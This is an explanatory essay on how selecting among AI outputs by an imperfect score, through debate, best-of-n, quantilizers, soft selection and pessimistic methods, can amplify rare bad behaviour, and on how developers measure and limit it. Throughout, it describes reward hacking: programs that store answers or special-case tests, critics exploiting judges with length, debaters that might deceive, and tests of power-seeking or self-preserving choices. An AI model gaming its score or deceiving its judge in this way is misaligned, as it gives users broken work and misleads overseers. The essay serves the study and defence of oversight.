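Selecting whatever persuades a judge may favour the truth over convincing falsehoods if someone argues the other side. In a debate, two models defend opposing answers and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the stories, but a tool marked their quotations as verified if they matched the text.

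To make the debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues sampled several arguments at each turn and kept the one that a preference model rated most convincing. The preference model could not read the story either. For comparison, they also had a single adviser argue for one answer, which was right half the time, while the judge asked questions. With GPT-4-Turbo as the expert and 16 arguments to choose from at each turn, judges answered correctly this often:

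| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Stronger selection made debaters more persuasive, and the judging model became more accurate because the debaters improved more when defending the right answer than the wrong one. With a single adviser instead of debaters, selection helped more when the adviser was wrong, and the judge's accuracy fell.

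The score, persuasiveness, was thus a good guide to truth in one arrangement and a poor one in the other. Verified quotations were part of the reason, since judges were less accurate when debaters could not quote the story. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right. Training had also encouraged their models to be honest, so the result may not hold for models willing to deceive.

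Later work supports parts of this result. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used the same kind of reading task but trained the debaters instead of selecting among their arguments, and judges again became more accurate. A talk about this work, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, criticises the earlier comparison with a single adviser because the judging model had believed the adviser about 90% of the time. Accuracy may therefore have fallen as much because the judge was gullible as because the adviser was persuasive. With a better-calibrated judge, debate was still the only method in which stronger debaters clearly improved accuracy. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued most persuasively for positions they held to be true, which may explain this.

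Debate helps less consistently when debaters have no text that is hidden from the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested such debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while a single adviser gave no improvement. Among judging models, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The study did not vary how strongly the system selected for persuasion, so it does not test Khan and colleagues' main finding. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a critic helps only if it recognises wrong answers better than the judge does and the judge checks the critic's claims.

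Arcadia Alignment, a research group, ran the closest later test in 2026. It measured whether the selected answers were correct, which matters more for a system's output than whether the judge was right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 difficult problems in coding, visual puzzles and Lean proofs, and a weaker model judged them. When the system kept only the judge's top choice, stronger selection raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points but lowered it on the coding problems.

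Showing the judge a critique of each solution removed the decline on the coding problems. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques gave no measurable further benefit, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest one. Letting the solver reply to the critique helped with coding and puzzles but reduced accuracy on the Lean problems.

In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, training with a critic largely prevented the decline in accuracy and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. But critics can exploit a judge too. In early trials without a word limit, they won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error.

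## Predicting and limiting the effect

A developer who knows the base rate of a behaviour can use the best-of-n ceiling to find the highest share of selected outputs that could show it. But a behaviour too rare to show up in an ordinary test can still appear in a high share of selected outputs.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer inspects 300 single outputs and finds no cheats. If the base rate were 1%, this would happen only 5% of the time, so the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. But if the rate is 1% and cheats always score higher than honest outputs, best-of-300 will return a cheat 95% of the time.

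The 5% and the 95% add up to 100% because both calculations use (1 − p)<sup>m</sup>, which is the probability that m single calls contain no cheat and also the probability that a pool of m candidates contains none. So if a test of m calls finds no cheats, however large m is, the base rate could still be high enough for best-of-n with a pool of m candidates to return a cheat 95% of the time.

To keep the selected share below s when the behaviour always wins, the base rate has to be below about s/n. A clean test of m calls shows with 95% confidence that the base rate is below about 3/m. The developer therefore needs about 3n/s clean calls:

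| Pool size | Clean calls for a share below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 280 | 580 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 2,800 | 5,800 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 300,000 |

For a behaviour to appear in less than 1% of outputs when each is selected from 100 candidates, its base rate must be no more than about one in 10,000. Confirming this takes about 30,000 calls in which the behaviour never appears. If a filter passes only 0.1% of honest attempts, a cheat that always passes must have a base rate below one in 100,000 to make up less than 1% of accepted outputs.

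Testing the whole system is easier. If none of 300 returned outputs shows the behaviour, its share of all returned outputs is probably below 1%. With 100 candidates per request, this test still takes 30,000 calls, but the developer has to inspect only 300 outputs. The test also measures how often the system selects the behaviour, so the developer doesn't have to assume the worst case.

The developer can also test with a larger pool than users will get. If a cheat appears in one call in 1,000 and always scores highest, best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time. Five outputs returned this way will include at least one cheat 99% of the time, compared with 0.5% for five outputs sampled without selection.

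A test can miss the problem if its pool is smaller than the one users will get, as several earlier examples showed. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, gives the general reason that a search may have to be powerful before it finds options that exploit a measure.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for predicting behaviour that is too rare to appear in testing. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that one output for that prompt shows the behaviour, which is the base rate for that prompt. If the behaviour is writing a specific text, they can calculate this probability from the model's token probabilities, even when it is far too small to observe by sampling.

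The forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in a test set of, say, 1,000 prompts.
2. Convert each probability to −log(−log p) and take the ten highest values.
3. Fit a straight line relating these values to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that exceed them.
4. Extend the line to rarer and more dangerous prompts.

The mathematics of extreme values gives some reason to expect that −log p for the worst of n prompts, where p is the elicitation probability, shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If this pattern holds, two more falls of a third give 6.1 and 4.1, so the forecast is 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

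Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large.

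Underestimates are the more dangerous errors, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the converted values underestimated 72% of the time. Another experiment used prompts that gave the model different jobs and personalities, and measured how likely it was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

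These forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts users will send. Users may change how they use a model, and attackers may adapt to it. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by at most a factor of about 1,000, while a widely used model receives billions of prompts.

The worst result across many prompts also differs from the best of many draws, just as heavy use differs from selection. Suppose every prompt has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. If 10,000 people each receive one output, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them sees the behaviour, but each person's own risk is only 0.01%. If one person's system draws 10,000 candidates and always selects the behaviour when it appears, that person's risk is 63%.

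More prompts make it likelier that somebody sends one with a high elicitation probability, and selection can then make the behaviour more common in the outputs for that prompt. Jones and colleagues did not study selection, but a developer can put their forecasts into the formula for the ceiling. At an elicitation probability of 1.7%, the worst prompt in 100,000 would return the behaviour up to 81% of the time with 100 candidates. If the true probability were ten times lower, the ceiling would be 15%. A forecast that is right to within a factor of ten may therefore not show whether the behaviour would be the usual output for that prompt.

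### Capping how much any output can gain

The simplest way to limit amplification is to draw fewer candidates. Best-of-n can make a behaviour at most n times as common, so with ten candidates, a behaviour that appears in 0.1% of calls can make up at most 1% of the returned outputs. This limit holds whatever is wrong with the score, but it also applies to good outputs. A correct solution that appears in 0.1% of calls will reach the user at most 1% of the time. Drawing fewer candidates does less to limit amplification by a filter, because the mix of accepted outputs on a task is the same at any pool size.

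Another approach is to draw a large pool without always picking the best candidate. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this under the name "quantilizer". MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the possible outputs by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, with the same relative probabilities as in single calls.

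The method has a guarantee that holds however wrong the score is. Let P(y) be the probability that a single call produces output y, and let c(y) be the harm it does, which is never negative. Outputs in the top fraction are returned with probability P(y)/q and all others with probability zero. The expected harm is therefore

∑ P(y)·c(y)/q over the top outputs ≤ (1/q) · ∑ P(y)·c(y) over all outputs

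The sum on the right is the expected harm of a single call, so the quantilizer multiplies expected harm by at most 1/q. If c is 1 for outputs that show a behaviour and 0 for the rest, the behaviour's share of selected outputs is at most p/q. A system with N candidates can approximate this by returning a random one of the k with the highest scores. Any output is then at most N/k times as common as in a single call, because each copy that the model draws is returned with probability at most 1/k.

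Best-of-n has the same kind of guarantee, with n in place of 1/q. Choosing at random from the top 1% therefore gives no better protection in the worst case than best-of-100. If a cheat always wins and appears in 0.1% of calls, the quantilizer returns it 10% of the time and best-of-100 returns it 9.5% of the time. If it appears in 1% of calls, the top 1% consists entirely of cheats, so the quantilizer always returns one, while best-of-100 returns one 63% of the time.

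For the same limit on amplification, a quantilizer gives better scores than taking the best of several draws. A random choice from the top tenth beats 95% of single draws on average, while the best of ten beats 91%. But a quantilizer needs a larger pool, because the system has to draw enough candidates to find out where the top tenth begins.

The guarantee is useful only if single calls seldom do harm. If most high-scoring outputs are harmful, a random choice among them will usually be harmful too. *Embedded Agency* compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. It also raises the question of how to estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk, which brings back the problem of measuring low base rates.

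The limit also weakens when a system selects repeatedly. An agent that chooses at random from the better half of its options at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times as common. To apply the limit to the whole run, the system would have to select among complete runs.

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019), a University of Cambridge talk notice, summarises Ryan Carey's study of when quantilizing best guarantees a minimum level of performance. According to the abstract, quantilizing gives a better guarantee than other strategies if the examples it imitates are good enough and the score overestimates performance. If the score underestimates performance, either plain imitation or full optimisation gives a better guarantee. This could happen with rare good solutions that the score undervalues, because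 a quantilizer may exclude them from the top fraction.

### Soft selection and calibration

Khalaf and colleagues studied soft best-of-n, which favours high scores without always taking the highest. It draws n candidates and returns one, choosing each with probability proportional to e<sup>λr</sup>, where r is the candidate's score. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

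Soft selection helps less when the cheat's lead is larger. In a pool of 100 with one cheat that scores 1 and 99 honest candidates that score 0.8, setting λ to 10 returns the cheat 7% of the time instead of always. If the honest candidates score 0, as when they all fail a test, the same setting returns the cheat 99.6% of the time. A quantilizer depends only on rank, so it would treat both pools the same. Soft selection also reduces the chance of returning a single excellent solution, especially when its lead is small.

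Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one to get the pool size, and returns the best candidate. It is designed to reach a given average score with as little KL divergence from single outputs as possible, and it comes within 0.007 nats of the minimum when scores are measured as ranks. It gives hardly any more protection against a rare behaviour than ordinary best-of-n. With an average pool of 100, a cheat that always wins and has a base rate of 1% is returned 63% of the time, the same as with ordinary best-of-100.

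All of these methods have a setting that someone must choose. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm HedgeTune does this with a set of outputs for which both the score and the true quality are known. It converts the scores to ranks and finds the setting at which true quality stops improving. For best-of-n, average quality is the integral of r(u)·n·u<sup>n−1</sup>, where r(u) is the true quality at rank u. The best n is where the derivative of this integral is zero:

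∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> r(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u<sup>n−1</sup> du = 0

With soft selection, choosing more sharply improves the average true quality as long as score rank and true quality have positive covariance among the selected outputs. The improvement stops when that covariance reaches zero.

The artificial test described earlier used a score that was wrong only for the top 5% of responses. With about 50 or more candidates, soft selection with λ tuned in this way gave about 10% higher true quality than best-of-n. A second test used small reward models trained to imitate a larger one, which stood in for true quality. When quality fell as the pool grew, a well-chosen λ kept it at its peak. When a small model's higher scores always went with lower true quality, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the score.

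HedgeTune takes little computing, but it needs reliable quality ratings, and the rated outputs may not include a rare behaviour. If the behaviour has a base rate of one in 10,000, a set of 1,000 outputs has a 90% chance of not containing it. HedgeTune would then have no data on the harm that selecting from a larger pool could do. HedgeTune also relies on the theorem that average quality has at most one turning point, but the counterexample given earlier has two.

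Khattar and colleagues tried soft selection on their simulated robot, with 75 candidates at each decision:

| Error in the predictions | Safe completions, best-of-75 | Safe completions, soft selection | Runs with a violation, best-of-75 | Runs with a violation, soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
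| Wrong object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

The table gives a favourable setting for each kind of error, and no single setting was best for all. Very soft selection lost most of the benefit of choosing. Khattar and colleagues also tried recalibrating the weights of the safety and progress scores. With an arm predicted to respond too strongly, soft selection alone gave 34 safe completions out of 50 on the hardest tasks near human hands, and adding recalibration raised this to 43. With an arm predicted to respond too weakly, recalibration worsened both safety and completion across the tasks not used for calibration.

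### Guarantees that don't weaken as the pool grows

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how well any method can do with an imperfect score. They measure the score's error by ε<sup>2</sup>, its average squared difference from true quality on single outputs. They compare the system with an ideal one that returns better outputs, and use a number C for how rare those outputs are in single calls. If the ideal system returns only the best 1% of outputs, C is 100. Leaving out constants, the average quality that best-of-N loses relative to the ideal is at most

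C·log(1/ε<sup>2</sup>)/N + √(N·ε<sup>2</sup>)

The first term shrinks as the pool grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain one of the better outputs. The second grows for the same reason that a quantilizer's limit on harm gets weaker as q shrinks: best-of-N can make any output up to N times as common. The average squared error among selected outputs can therefore be up to N times as large, and the typical error up to √N times. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and the typical error ε is 0.05, this term is 0.5 for 100 candidates and 1 for 400, at which point the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

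Even with the best pool size, the loss under best-of-N can be proportional to ε<sup>2/3</sup>, while the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to ε. For an error ε of 0.001, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001, again ignoring constants. Huang and colleagues propose a method called InferenceTimePessimism that achieves the better rate. It uses the pool to find a cut-off score, accepts candidates at random with probabilities proportional to how far they score above the cut-off, and returns the first one accepted.

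A parameter β sets the cut-off so that scores exceed it by β on average, counting the excess as zero for scores below the cut-off. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, no output can become more than 11 times as common. That limit holds however many candidates the system draws. The best β depends on ε and C, which developers usually don't know.

Huang and colleagues tested their method against best-of-8,192 with the small model Phi-3-Mini, using three benchmarks and four reward models. With the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% compared with single answers, while their method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and their method raised it by 12.4%. Their method had the higher average in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. They also chose the best β for each comparison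 but not the best pool size for best-of-n, which favours their method.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable view of best-of-n by measuring success by the win rate instead, which is how often the selected output is better than a random single output. They argue that this suits tasks where people can say which of two answers is better but can't give either a meaningful number. They also measure the score's error by comparing pairs, as how often it ranks two single outputs wrongly. They prove that, by this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method, apart from a logarithmic factor. It still gets worse if n is too large.

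Win rate is a poor measure of unsafe behaviour because it ignores how bad a losing output is. A system that returns an excellent output 90% of the time and a disastrous one 10% of the time has a win rate of about 90%. It scores higher than a system that always returns an output slightly better than 85% of single outputs, which has a win rate of 85%. A proof that best-of-n is optimal by win rate therefore gives little reassurance about rare, serious harm.

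Sriraman and Block also give a version whose guarantee does not weaken as the pool grows. They penalise a system for making outputs more than M times as common as in single calls, and show that the best response to this penalty is to choose at random from the top 1/M of outputs. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, which they derive from a different starting point. Leaving out constants again, a faulty score lowers the win rate by at most M times the rate of wrongly ranked pairs. Someone still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual method where a guarantee for large pools isn't needed.

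Wahi's five-output example allows a direct comparison of these methods. The rarest output, e, has a base rate of 0.5%, the highest score and a true quality of only 0.10. The settings for the moderate versions below were chosen with knowledge of the true qualities, so they show each method at its best:

| Selection | Share of e | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 0.5% | 0.31 |
| Best of 8 | 4% | 0.68 |
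| Best of 1,000 | 99% | 0.10 |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 6, very large pool | 6% | 0.67 |
| Huang and colleagues' method, β = 0.075 | 4% | 0.76 |
| Random choice from the top 20% | 2.5% | 0.79 |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 50% | 0.25 |

The moderate settings all return e on 6% of requests or fewer. If e were instead an excellent solution that the score had correctly ranked first, the shares would be the same. Best-of-1,000 would return it on almost every request, and the moderate settings would still rarely return it. These methods depend only on the scores and on how often outputs appear, so they can't suppress a rare bad output without also suppressing a rare good one with the same score.

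### Marking down unfamiliar outputs

A system needs more information to distinguish between two rare outputs with the same score. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) use how unfamiliar each output is to the reward model. They argue that a reward model is reliable on typical answers but can give high scores to strange ones for bad reasons.

The method first trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The prediction tends to be less accurate on unfamiliar answers, so the system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each candidate's score and returns the candidate with the highest adjusted score. This takes about as much extra computing as scoring each candidate a second time.

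Yu and colleagues tested the method on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, after training the network only on answers to GSM8K problems. Each entry below gives the highest accuracy at any pool size, then the accuracy with 512 candidates:

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
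| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder benchmarks, the system did best when it returned the most familiar answer without using the reward model, so the penalty may have worked there mainly because the reward model was making the results worse. Part of the benefit may also come from how the answers were presented. In an example that Yu and colleagues discuss, the penalised answer was wrong and not in the required format, while the favoured one was short, correct and properly formatted.

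The strength of the penalty had only a moderate effect. On GSM8K, accuracy with 512 candidates was between 80% and 81% for all settings from 0.6 to 1, where 1 means using the penalty alone. A larger prediction network reproduced the reward model's features better but led to worse answers being selected, probably because it also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers well.

Yu and colleagues criticise Huang and colleagues' method as too conservative, because it can hold back an answer that is unusual but better. Their own penalty could also lower the score of an original proof, which may look as strange to the network as a cheat does. It might also miss a special-cased program that looks like ordinary code. The penalty therefore helps most when good answers resemble one another and bad ones don't, as is likely for school mathematics problems with a set format.

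### Checking the winner

Checking whether an output does its job can reject a rare cheat and keep a rare good solution. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of AlphaEvolve, recommends this for the winning programs in a search, in which AlphaEvolve repeatedly revises programs and keeps those that score well. The guide advises users to test the winners on held-out data after the search and to hide the scoring code from the model. It also suggests running each program twice on the same input to expose those that exploit randomness, and checking running times, because a program that finishes in microseconds has probably stored the answers.

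People can also audit a sample of a system's outputs. If a behaviour appears in 5% of them, inspecting 60 will reveal at least one case about 95% of the time. The audit protects other users only if someone then changes the system. An auditor with little time could start with winners from pools in which almost every other candidate failed, since selection tends to amplify cheats most on hard tasks. Those pools may also contain rare genuine solutions, and a program may be fast because its algorithm is good, so auditors should inspect suspicious outputs more closely rather than reject them automatically.

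The value of a second check depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. In an earlier example, a cheat had a base rate of 1% and always passed a filter that only 5% of honest attempts passed, so 17% of accepted outputs were cheats. Suppose that a second check accepts every honest output that passed the first:

| Cheats caught by the second check, among those that passed the first | Cheats among the outputs that pass both |
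|---|---|
| 90% (independent errors) | 2% |
| 50% (partly shared errors) | 9% |
| None (fully shared errors) | 17% |

By the odds rule, adding an independent check that lets through a tenth of the cheats divides their odds by ten. But if both checks catch the same obvious 90%, the second catches none of the cheats that the first missed, and the odds don't change. It is more useful to test the second check on bad outputs that have already passed the first, because a test on cheats in general would still show it catching 90%. As with judge panels, adding another check of the same kind may achieve little.

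It also matters what the system does after a rejection. Take a cheat with a base rate of 1% that always has the highest score, and a second check that catches 90% of cheats independently of their score and accepts all honest outputs. The system returns a cheat this often:

| After the second check rejects the winner | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Return nothing | 6% | 10% |
| Try the candidate with the next-highest score | 10% | 63% |
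| Draw a new pool and start again | 15% | over 99.9% |

If the system returns nothing when the second check rejects an answer, at most 10% of requests can end with a cheat, because only one answer per request goes to that check. But cheats still make up about 15% of the answers it returns with 100 candidates, and nearly all of them with 1,000. If the system keeps trying after a rejection, it also selects for cheats that the second check misses. Starting again with a new pool is worst, because a pool of 1,000 almost never has an honest winner, so the system keeps submitting cheats until one passes.

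In this example, returning nothing leaves 57% of requests unanswered with 100 candidates and 90% with 1,000. That is the right result when the task is impossible. But when there are honest solutions further down the ranking, the user doesn't get them unless a person looks through the pool.

Holding back a check also leaves the selector with less information. If the shop used only five of its ten tests to choose a repair and kept the other five for the final check, more partial repairs would be selected and then fail it. A check that sometimes rejects correct work does the most harm when correct solutions are rare, because the pool may contain only one. When the task is important enough, developers can reduce this loss by more closely inspecting selected solutions that the check rejects.

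A held-out check stays independent only if nobody uses its results to choose among alternatives. If developers try many prompts or scoring rules and keep the one whose selected outputs pass most often, they are selecting on the check as well. They then need fresh tests to measure how many of the passing outputs are good.
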